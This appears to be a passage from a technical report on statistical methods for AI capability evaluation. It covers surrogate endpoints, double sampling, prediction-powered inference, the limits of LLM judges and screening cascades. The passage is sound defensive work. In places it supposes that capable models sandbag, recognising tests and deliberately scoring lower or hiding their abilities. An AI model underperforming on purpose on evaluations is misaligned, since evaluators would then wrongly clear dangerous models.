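A rule-out test is most vulnerable to biases that lower scores, because they can lead an evaluator to clear a dangerous model. Biases that raise scores mainly waste money on unnecessary studies. SecureBio describes scores as typically lower bounds on capability, which is reasonable only if the answers haven't leaked. For example, if leakage adds 15 points and weak elicitation takes away 10, the score is 5 points too high.

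Leakage can also cause errors through calibration. Suppose an evaluator runs both a proxy benchmark and the definitive study on older models that were trained on the benchmark's answers, and the benchmark overstates their ability by 15 points. If the evaluator then subtracts 15 points from the score of a new model that wasn't trained on the answers, the corrected score will be 15 points too low.

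Sandbagging is especially awkward because it probably becomes easier as models become more capable, so the bias is related to the target. For example, if four models have true values of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the two strongest recognise the test and hold back 25 points, the scores are 40, 50, 35 and 45. The correlation between true values and scores is then zero, although an evaluator who had calibrated on only the two weaker models would have found perfect agreement.

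### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In medicine, a proxy that replaces the outcome patients care about is called a *surrogate endpoint*. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved drugs for irregular heartbeats.

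People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles. According to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although no follow-up trial had examined whether suppressing the extra beats reduced deaths.

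The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial studied heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to a drug or placebo. Everyone in the randomized comparison had therefore already shown the desired response on the proxy.

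*Preliminary report* (1989) found that after ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, the kind of harm doctors had hoped to prevent, numbered 33 with the drugs and 9 with placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

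Patients with more extra beats did die more often, and that correlation had justified the drugs. But it was a correlation across patients, and doctors needed to know what would happen when a drug removed the beats. One possible explanation is that damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths, so suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place while the drug does some harm of its own. The investigators couldn't confirm this or any other mechanism, even in their final analysis. A larger study of the correlation wouldn't have revealed the danger, because it would have contained no information about the drugs.

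The trial's result also applies to a particular population. The investigators wrote that they did not know whether it held for other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have since extended the result to forms of heart disease the trial never covered.

### When a surrogate is valid

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information:

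P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The arrhythmia drugs did not meet this condition. If the number of extra beats had captured everything relevant about the drugs, treated patients would have died less often than untreated patients.

The condition also applies to a safety measure for an AI model. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data, and the model's score on a virology benchmark falls. If the benchmark is run without web search but users have it, the model may find the papers online, leaving uplift almost unchanged. The filtered model would then help novices more than another model with the same benchmark score.

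High correlation doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers a trial in which surrogate and outcome correlate perfectly within each group, but along different lines. For example, if the outcome equals the surrogate in the control group and twice the surrogate in the treated group, a treatment that lowers the average surrogate from 50 to 40 raises the average outcome from 50 to 80. The paper's real example is a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer. Fewer men on the drug developed cancer, but more developed high-grade cancer, which is generally more likely to kill, so the number of cancers alone could be misleading about the drug's effect on deaths.

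Manyara and colleagues consider Prentice's standard conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking it directly requires data on the true outcome under the treatment in question, and an evaluator who has those data hardly needs the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses another problem, which is that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. Patients who happen to have the same surrogate level may differ in other ways that affect the outcome, so comparing them is not equivalent to setting that level in an experiment.

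A surrogate that meets the standard can still mislead an evaluator who looks only at averages. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that Prentice's criterion and several later ones allow the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose patients die if their surrogate level is 0 and live if it is 1 or more. Everyone on placebo has a level of 1. A drug raises half the patients to 10 and lowers the other half to 0, so the average rises from 1 to 5 but half the patients die.

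A more practical approach is to collect past trials that measured both surrogate and outcome, and to check whether treatments with larger effects on one had larger effects on the other. Buyse and colleagues show that the result can differ greatly from the correlation across patients. Among breast cancer patients given drugs before surgery, those with no invasive tumour left by the time of the operation had less than half the others' rate of later relapse, other cancer events or death. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no invasive tumour left accounted for only 3% of the variance in its effect on those later events. In HER2-positive breast cancer, by contrast, effects on the time to recurrence or death accounted for 85% of the variance in effects on overall survival, and using this surrogate could halve the wait for a trial's results.

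Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason for such discrepancies may be that doctors act on the surrogate. If doctors treat patients more aggressively when some tumour remains, those patients' outcomes move closer to those of patients with no remaining tumour, and the surrogate seems less predictive than it was. Similarly, if developers added stronger safeguards to high-scoring models, benchmark scores would seem less predictive when compared with the uplift from the released versions.

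Only a minority of surrogates pass this check, at least in cancer research. Manyara and colleagues cite a review in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less between effects on the surrogate and on overall survival, and only 23% reached 0.85. The review counts 0.7 as low, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues would accept 0.25 for a laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one.

The approach also yields a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which an evaluator can conclude that the treatment also affects the true outcome. The threshold is high when there are few past trials or the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome is weak, so it accounts for uncertainty about that relationship. An AI evaluator could set a threshold for benchmark scores in the same way, but would need uplift results for many more models than anyone has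 published.

Past trials cannot guarantee that a surrogate will work for a new kind of treatment. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and strokes, but combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol and raises that rate. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) makes the same point about checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that work through the immune system. These drugs affect tumours differently from chemotherapy, so findings from chemotherapy trials about tumour shrinkage as a surrogate may not hold for them. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation between effects on tumour shrinkage and effects on survival was 0.57, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.89.

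Regulators sometimes accept a doubtful surrogate provisionally and require the definitive study afterwards. For example, the FDA approved flosequinan, a heart failure drug that improved patients' ability to exercise, on condition that a trial measure deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that the trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

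## Splitting a budget to estimate one quantity

To estimate an average, an evaluator can score many items with the proxy, take definitive measurements of a random few, and use those few to correct the average of the rest. The items may be answers, participants' written plans or whole models, depending on what the average covers. Here ρ is the correlation across those items.

The method only works if the evaluator can take both measurements on the same items, so it can't combine a benchmark with a laboratory trial for a single model, because the two share no items. It suits grading much better. If novices in an uplift study write plans that take an expert hours to mark, a language model can mark all of them and the expert can mark a random sample. A foundation could also use the method to estimate average uplift across many models by running a benchmark on all of them and trials on a few.

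### Double sampling

Survey statisticians call this design *double sampling* or *two-phase sampling*. Kono writes in *Note on the Double Sampling Method* that Jerzy Neyman gave the first theory of the design in 1938, for surveys that use the cheap measurement to sort a population into groups. Ahmed and Bonham, in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, describe a version in which researchers take both direct and indirect measurements in one phase and only indirect ones in the other.

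For example, a language model marks 1,000 plans and gives them an average of 70. An expert marks 100 of the plans, chosen at random, and gives them an average of 60. The language model's average for those same 100 plans is 72, so they were probably slightly better than the rest. The evaluator should therefore adjust the expert's 60 downwards:

estimate = expert average + slope × (model's average for all plans − model's average for the marked plans).

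The estimate is 60 + (70 − 72) = 58 with a slope of 1, and 59 with a slope of 0.5. The slope that minimizes the variance is ρ times the standard deviation of the expert's marks divided by that of the model's marks, as in an ordinary regression.

In this example, the language model marks plans 12 points too high on average, but that doesn't matter, because the formula uses only differences between the model's own marks. Even if the model's bias varies from plan to plan, the correction still works on average as long as the plans the expert marks are a random sample of the same population.

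### The best split

To find the variance of this estimate, divide each expert mark into the part that a straight line predicts from the model's mark and the part left over. If the expert's marks have variance σ², the predictable part has variance ρ²σ² and the remainder has variance (1 − ρ²)σ². The evaluator knows the predictable part for all N plans but the remainder only for the n plans that the expert marked, so

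variance = σ² [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

This treats the slope as known. Estimating it from the paired marks adds a little variance, which matters only when n is small.

More proxy scores reduce only the second term. Even with unlimited proxy scores, the variance cannot fall below (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, so the proxy helps at most as much as multiplying the number of definitive measurements by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 2.8 when ρ is 0.8 and only 1.3 when ρ is 0.5.

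If a definitive measurement costs 1 and a proxy measurement costs k, the budget is B = n + kN. At the best split, moving a little money from one kind of measurement to the other makes no difference to the variance. That requires (1 − ρ²)/n² = ρ²/(kN²), which gives

N/n = ρ / √(k(1 − ρ²)).

The share of the budget that goes to the proxy is then

ρ√k / (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√k).

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, a *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) paper on a more general problem, gives a solution of the same form.

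If a budget would pay for 100 definitive measurements, k is 0.01 and ρ is 0.8, the best split buys 88 definitive measurements and about 1,180 proxy scores, with 12% of the money spent on the proxy. The variance is then 46% of what 100 definitive measurements alone would give, so the estimate is as precise as one from 216 definitive measurements. If ρ is 0.5, the best split spends 5.5% of the money on the proxy, and the variance is 84% of what definitive measurements alone would give.

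So even a good proxy that costs a hundredth as much as a definitive measurement should get only a small part of the budget. A little money buys enough proxy scores to make the second term of the variance small, and after that, reducing the variance much further takes more definitive measurements.

### When the proxy is not worth buying

Each proxy score takes money away from definitive measurements, so a weak proxy can make the estimate worse. At the best split, the variance as a fraction of the target-only variance is

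(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√k)².

Setting this below 1 and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

ρ² > 4k / (1 + k)².

When k is 0.01, a proxy with ρ below about 0.2 is not worth buying. The table gives the break-even correlation for other cost ratios, along with the variance under the best split as a percentage of the target-only variance.

| k | Break-even ρ | Variance at ρ = 0.5 | Variance at ρ = 0.8 | Variance at ρ = 0.95 |
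|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 78% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 84% | 46% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | not worth buying | 73% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | not worth buying | not worth buying | 97% |

Making a cheap proxy cheaper reduces the variance much less than making it more accurate. At a ρ of 0.8, cutting k from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the variance only from 46% to 39%. Raising ρ to 0.95 while keeping k at 0.01 lowers it to 17%.

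Kono asked when Neyman's design beats a simple random sample of the same cost, and gave a sufficient condition for the case where both measurements follow a normal distribution. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter wrote a function for the statistical language R that makes the same comparison by calculating the ratio of the two variances.

These formulas assume that the proxy's cost is proportional to the number of scores. An evaluator who has to build the proxy first should subtract that cost from the budget and split the remainder. With a k of 0.01 and a ρ of 0.8, the proxy is worthwhile if building it takes less than 54% of the budget. At a ρ of 0.5 the limit is 16%, so a new benchmark of moderate quality only makes sense for a large programme of studies.

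### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) applies the same idea to scores from machine-learning models. Angelopoulos, Bates and co-authors introduced it in *Science* in 2023. In the basic form, the evaluator averages the proxy scores of many items, then adds the average of definitive score minus proxy score on the paired items. In the plans example, this gives 70 + (60 − 72) = 58, the same as the regression estimate with a slope of 1. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) identifies it with a standard estimator from survey sampling. For pass/fail automatic graders, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes, and the evaluator does not have to model the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

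Fixing the slope at 1 can increase the variance of the estimate. If proxy and definitive scores have the same variance σ², their differences have variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². This exceeds σ² whenever ρ is below 0.5, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the proxy even if it were free. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by choosing the weight on the proxy that minimizes the variance, which gives the regression formula above.

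An uplift study can easily break the requirement that proxy errors be alike in paired and unpaired items. An automatic grader might overrate plans by 10 points when their writers had AI, perhaps because of the style, but grade the control group's plans accurately. An evaluator who computes one correction from equal numbers of both groups will subtract 5 points from everyone, and the estimated difference between the groups will still be 10 points too high. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* recommends comparing the errors in the two groups for this reason. Computing a separate correction for each group solves the problem but leaves fewer paired marks for each correction.

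The case for combining proxy tests with definitive studies depends on the proxy being biased. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that grade the same answers at different prices, and assumes that all of them are unbiased with independent errors. The best policy is then to spend the whole budget for an answer on the grader with the lowest product of cost and variance. A grader that costs 1 with a variance of 400 would beat one that costs 10 with a variance of 50. If those assumptions held for a proxy and a definitive study, an evaluator could buy only the one that gave more precision for the money.

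### How many items to label, and which

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask what share of items an evaluator should *label*, meaning measure definitively, after scoring each with the proxy. Let E be the average squared difference between the two scores and V the variance of the definitive scores. Their Proposition 1 gives the best fixed rate as

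labelling rate = √(k × E / (V − E)), if E < V/(1 + k).

Otherwise the evaluator should label every item. If the proxy has already been rescaled to be the best linear predictor of the definitive score, E is (1 − ρ²)σ², and the rate n/N is the same as before.

Rescaling matters because E includes any constant offset. If the definitive scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a rescaled proxy has a ρ of 0.8, E is 36 and V is 100. Adding 10 points to every proxy score raises E to 136, and the rule would then call for labelling everything, even though the proxy is as informative as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by calibrating the proxy.

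In terms of correlation, their condition is ρ² > k/(1 + k). It determines when to label only some items if the evaluator has already paid for the proxy. Buying the proxy is worthwhile only if ρ² > 4k/(1 + k)², a stricter condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues don't state. It follows from comparing the best split with a design that has no proxy. For small k, the proxy has to explain almost four times as much variance to meet the stricter condition as to meet the first.

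For instance, with a k of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.8, Proposition 1 gives a labelling rate of 53%. The variance is then 136% of what the same money would achieve with definitive measurements alone. That beats the 150% from paying for the proxy and still labelling every item, but it would be better not to buy the proxy. The difference between the conditions is harmless when the proxy is nearly free, but it matters when the proxy is expensive, such as an AI agent that works for hours on each task.

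Their Proposition 2 lets the labelling rate vary between items. The evaluator should label each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared proxy error, and always label items whose expected error is above a threshold. Suppose the proxy is typically wrong by 1 point on half the items and by 4 points on the other half. If the evaluator can label 10% of the items, the best rates are 4% and 16%. Compared with a flat 10% rate, these reduce the variance from the proxy's errors by about a quarter. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator divides each correction by the item's labelling probability, so corrections from the half with smaller errors are multiplied by 25.

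This rule is a form of *Neyman allocation*, which goes back to Neyman's 1934 paper on sampling more heavily from groups that vary more. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses the same square-root rule for a broader class of estimates.

Every item needs some chance of being labelled, including those that look easy. As *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) points out, labelling the most uncertain items until the money runs out leaves the rest with no chance of selection, and without further assumptions no unbiased estimate of their total exists. If the proxy is confidently wrong about some of them, the evaluator will never find out.

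Varying the rate often brings only a modest gain. Kim (2026) calculates in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that it saves up to 12.9% of human ratings when the proxy explains 80% of the variance for one type of item and 10% for another. When the figures are 60% and 30%, it saves barely 2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their methods by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, using 1,073 comparisons of model answers from Chatbot Arena. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the variable-rate method needed about 40% of the budget that definitive labels alone required. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

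But the definitive label in this experiment was the majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the proxy was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's votes. The experiment shows that a small language model can predict a larger one's labels, which is probably much easier than predicting people's. Saving 60% at a flat labelling rate would require a ρ of at least 0.77, even with a free proxy. The researchers had also set the labelling rates using comparisons between other models. When they instead first labelled 200 items to learn the rates, the absolute improvement was smaller.

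They did use human labels in another test, where people judged whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. Both methods beat human labels alone, but varying the rate was little better than keeping it flat. The proxy's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly, and a hypothetical policy based on the true errors would often have done much better.

### When the grader is no better than the model it grades

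Language models are popular as cheap graders, and the usual justification is that they often agree with people. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show that agreement is the wrong measure and that the possible savings are small for the newest models. They consider the case where a language model judges answers as right or wrong.

Using the judge's scores without correction can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15, so B is better by 95 to 85. If the judge's answers serve as the key, however, A scores 95 because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. B scores only 85 because it is marked wrong on the 15 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner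 and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right.

Real models don't overlap so neatly. On the MMLU knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge the ten highest-scoring models of July 2024. The judge was 79% accurate, and its labels changed the ranking considerably without fully reversing it.

A judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still be too biased to rank two models correctly. If it agrees with the true score on a share r of answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so two models could need to differ by more than 2(1 − r) before its scores are sure to rank them correctly. GPT-4 agrees with experts about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, so its ranking would be sure to be right only for differences of more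 than 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, which would require more than 99% agreement. These are worst cases, and an actual judge may be much less biased, but the agreement rate alone can't show that.

An evaluator can remove the bias with prediction-powered inference, but even then high agreement doesn't guarantee savings. For example, if a model gets 90% of its answers right and a judge marks a random 90% of them as right, the judge's marks will match the true ones 82% of the time, with no average bias. Yet ρ is zero, so the marks contain no information about which answers are right.

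Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. A judge can therefore reduce the number of definitive labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case, even unlimited judgments can at best halve the number of definitive labels needed.

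Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but marks 100 right answers as wrong, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the value of the labels by 1.8.

Paying for the proxy lowers the saving further. When ρ² is 0.5 and k is 0.01, the variance at the best split is 60% of the target-only figure, so the evaluator saves 40% of the budget instead of half.

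In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the possible saving in labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and it was often well below two. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped, but the factor was still below two for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues also note that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

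The experiments used models from 2024, but better judges alone won't remove the limit, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model under evaluation. The limit can be avoided where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as may be the case for some mathematical proofs, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialized grader. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The result also assumes the same labelling rate for every item, but in the experiments, grouping items before sampling rarely produced savings above a factor of two for leading models.

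The 60% saving that Angelopoulos and colleagues achieved on Chatbot Arena doesn't contradict this result. Their proxy was trained on data from the same source as the definitive labels, and GPT-4's win rate is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict the winner of a comparison.

The factor-of-two limit also applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, using their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision.

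### Planning sample sizes

In practice, evaluators often buy too few definitive labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five configurations of language models on about 5,000 prompts. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 provided the definitive scores at roughly 16 times the price. Their rule for the split, the *square-root allocation law*, is

labels / proxy scores = √(cost ratio) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance).

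Calibration variance is the uncertainty each label contributes to the correction, and evaluation variance is the uncertainty each prompt contributes even when the correction is perfect. In the regression formula they are (1 − ρ²)σ² and ρ²σ², so the split is the same as before.

The law also implies that, at the best split, each kind of measurement's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, a labelling rate of 5%, Landesberg and Narayan found that about 90% of the variance came from the correction. At their cost ratio of 0.064, the labels accounted for only 44% of the spending. From these figures they calculate that the best labelling rate was about 17%.

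With the best split, the same money would have bought about 490 prompts and 83 labels, and the variance would have been a quarter lower. If the regression formula holds here, their figures imply a ρ of about 0.83. The 5% design would then have had 79% of the variance of a design with no proxy, and the best split would have had 59%.

Landesberg and Narayan defend the 5% rate as a way to save money. With all 5,000 prompts, this design ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for definitive scores on every response. The saving is real for someone who only needs the ranking, but the two designs aren't equally precise. Fewer definitive scores might also have ranked such different configurations correctly for much less than $55.

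The saving also depends on using one correction for all five configurations. The correction came from a standard configuration, and it failed for one instructed to confuse and mislead the user, where the judge's corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each configuration with 50 to 200 labels of its own, but their cost figures leave out these checks. Using no correction was much worse, since the 95% intervals computed from the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

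An evaluator who needs a certain precision can solve the variance formula for the number of labels. In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human ratings without a proxy, and the available proxy explains 70% of the variance. With 2,000 proxy ratings, the study needs only 65 human ratings, and it needs at least 60 however many proxy ratings it uses. With 100 human ratings, 400 proxy ratings are enough. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, in which the number of labels needed falls by roughly the share of variance that the proxy explains.

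These calculations need a value for ρ before the study starts, and a small pilot gives only a rough one. If the proxy in Kim's example explains 50% of the variance instead of 70%, the 65 human and 2,000 proxy ratings are worth 126 human ratings instead of 200. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* uses a two-stage design that estimates the variances from a pilot, then applies the formula to divide the remaining budget. Adapting the choice of items throughout the study is harder to analyse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance.

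A wrong guess about ρ harms the forecast of precision more than it harms the split. If k is 0.01 and an evaluator plans for a ρ of 0.8 when it is really 0.5, the variance will be 87% of the target-only variance, close to the 84% the best split would give. But the evaluator expected 46%, so a study sized using that forecast will be much too small.

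## Screening cascades: filtering candidates in stages

Errors on individual candidates partly cancel when an evaluator estimates an average, but not when the evaluator has to decide about each candidate separately, such as which of 200 combinations of model and pathogen route deserve a human trial. In a *screening cascade*, the evaluator makes these decisions in stages, running the cheapest test on every candidate, a more expensive test on those it flags, and the definitive study on those that remain.

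A test's *sensitivity* is the share of hazardous candidates it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless candidates it clears. In drug discovery, the test flags promising candidates instead of hazardous ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Costs and errors, stage by stage

In an invented example, 10 of 200 candidates are truly hazardous. Stage 1 costs $1,000 per candidate and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Stage 2 costs $30,000 per candidate, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. Stage 3 is a definitive study that costs $1 million per candidate and, for simplicity, is assumed to be error-free.

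On average, stage 1 flags 9.5 of the 10 hazards. It also flags 20% of the 190 harmless candidates, or 38, so 47.5 candidates go on to stage 2. Stage 2 flags 90% of the 9.5 hazards and 10% of the 38 harmless candidates, which leaves 8.55 + 3.8 = 12.35 candidates for stage 3.

| Stage | Candidates tested | Hazards among them | Cost of the stage | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | $0.2 million | 0.5 |
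| 2 | 47.5 | 9.5 | $1.4 million | 0.95 |
| 3 | 12.35 | 8.55 | $12.35 million | 0 |

The total is about $14 million, compared with $200 million for studying every candidate. In general, the expected cost per candidate is

c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₁q₂c₃,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the prices of the three stages, q₁ is the share of candidates that stage 1 flags, and q₂ is the share of those that stage 2 also flags. Definitive studies still take 88% of the money. Halving the price of stage 1 would therefore save only $100,000, while raising its specificity from 0.80 to 0.90 would save about $2.5 million.

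True and false positive rates each multiply across the stages, so the cascade flags 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of hazards and 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of harmless candidates. Scannell and Bosley track drug programmes in the same way, using the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. Each stage multiplies this ratio by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Here the ratio of hazardous to harmless candidates starts at 1 to 19, rises to 1 to 4 after stage 1, and reaches 9 to 4 after stage 2.

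Later stages can't catch the 1.45 hazards missed on average, because they never examine a candidate that an earlier stage cleared. A better definitive study wouldn't find these hazards, and a perfect stage 2 would still leave the 0.5 that stage 1 missed. If each hazard is missed independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 79%.

The results cover only the candidates that reached stage 3, so they don't show these misses. The evaluator can look for them by running definitive studies on a random sample of cleared candidates, but this is expensive. Stage 1 clears 152.5 candidates, including 0.5 hazards, so finding one hazard would take about 305 studies on average. About 1 in 37 of the candidates that stage 2 clears is hazardous, so an audit there would need far fewer studies to find one.

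### When the stages share blind spots

These figures assume that stage 2 is as accurate on the candidates stage 1 flagged as on any others. That is unlikely if both stages are, say, written biology tests with a similar format. In the extreme case, stage 2 flags only candidates that stage 1 also flags, while both tests keep their overall sensitivity and specificity. Stage 2 still flags 10% of the 190 harmless candidates, but all 19 of them are now among the 38 that reach it. The evaluator has to run 28 definitive studies instead of 12.35, and the total cost doubles to $29.6 million.

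The number of missed hazards falls from 1.45 to 1 because the hazards that stage 1 misses are ones that stage 2 would have missed anyway. Scannell and Bosley find the same trade-off in their simulations. When two tests are less correlated, a larger share of the candidates that pass both are good, but the evaluator has to screen more candidates to find each good one.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous when they make the sensitivity figures wrong. Suppose the evaluator measured both sensitivities on familiar kinds of hazard, but 2 of the 10 hazards are of a new kind that neither test can detect. The cascade then misses those 2 and, on average, 1.16 of the other 8, for a total of 3.16. Running stage 2 on a sample of the candidates that stage 1 cleared wouldn't reveal the problem, because stage 2 can't detect the new kind either.

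Using two very different tests helps most if the evaluator runs both on every candidate and escalates whenever either flags one. If their errors are independent, this rule misses only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of hazards, or 0.05 of the 10 on average. If stage 2 also misses every hazard that stage 1 misses, the average rises to 0.5. Even with independent errors, the rule would send about 63 candidates to definitive studies, at a total cost of $69 million.

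### Where to set the escalation threshold

The *escalation threshold* is the score at which a candidate goes on to the next stage. To set it, the evaluator needs the cost of the study, C, and the loss it would avert if the candidate is hazardous, L. Let p be the probability that the candidate is hazardous, given its score. Running the study costs C. Skipping it costs pL on average, so the evaluator should escalate when pL > C, or

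p > C / L.

A $1 million study that would avert a $100 million loss is worthwhile if the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%. If the study detects only 80% of hazards, it averts an average of $80 million when a hazard exists, so the threshold rises to 1.25%.

The threshold for entering an intermediate stage is lower, because the next test is cheap and will stop most false alarms. In the example, sending a harmless candidate to stage 2 costs $30,000 plus a 10% chance of a $1 million study, or $130,000 on average. A hazardous one costs $930,000 but has a 90% chance of being caught. The evaluator should therefore send a candidate to stage 2 when

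p > 130,000 / (0.9L − 800,000).

If L is $20 million, this is 0.76%, while the threshold for going straight to the definitive study is 5%.

To turn a probability into a score, the evaluator needs to know how the scores of hazardous and harmless candidates are distributed. Assume both follow normal curves with the same spread and averages 2.49 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives stage 1 the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 used above. The odds that a candidate with a given score is hazardous equal the odds before testing, 1/19, multiplied by the ratio of the hazardous curve's height to the harmless curve's height at that score. The table shows the best thresholds if stage 1 sends candidates directly to the $1 million study.

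| Loss from one missed hazard | Escalate above a probability of | Sensitivity | Specificity | Studies | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | 89% | 89% | 29 | 1.07 |
| $100 million | 1% | 97% | 72% | 63 | 0.28 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 99.8% | 36% | 131 | 0.02 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 99.99% | 10% | 181 | 0.001 |

When a miss would be catastrophic, the first filter should be very loose. If each miss costs $1 billion, the evaluator should study 131 of the 200 candidates, even though only 10 are hazardous. A test that clears a third of the candidates and almost never clears a hazard is still useful, because it avoids 69 studies at a cost of $200,000.

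Some common rules for choosing a threshold ignore these stakes. Some laboratories, for instance, choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) proves that this threshold makes sensitivity and specificity equal when the two curves are normal and have equal spread. In the example, this threshold is in the first row of the table, and it is the best choice only because C/L happens to equal the share of candidates that are hazardous. If the loss were $1 billion, the same threshold would save $102 million on studies but add about $1 billion in expected losses.

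The bottom rows of the table depend on the far tails of the normal curves, where an evaluator will rarely have data. Suppose 1% of hazardous candidates score exactly as harmless ones do, perhaps because those models hide their abilities. Then a candidate's probability of being hazardous can't fall below about 0.05%, however low its score. If a missed hazard costs more than $1.9 billion, no score is low enough to clear a candidate, and the evaluator should study all 200.

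### When a cascade stops saving money

Even with fixed thresholds, the evaluator can choose which stages to use. Stage 2 costs $1.4 million and avoids 35 definitive studies, for a net saving of $33.7 million. But it misses 0.95 additional hazards, so it is worthwhile only if a missed hazard costs less than $35.5 million. The same comparison gives the range of costs per missed hazard in which each design has the lowest total of testing costs and expected losses.

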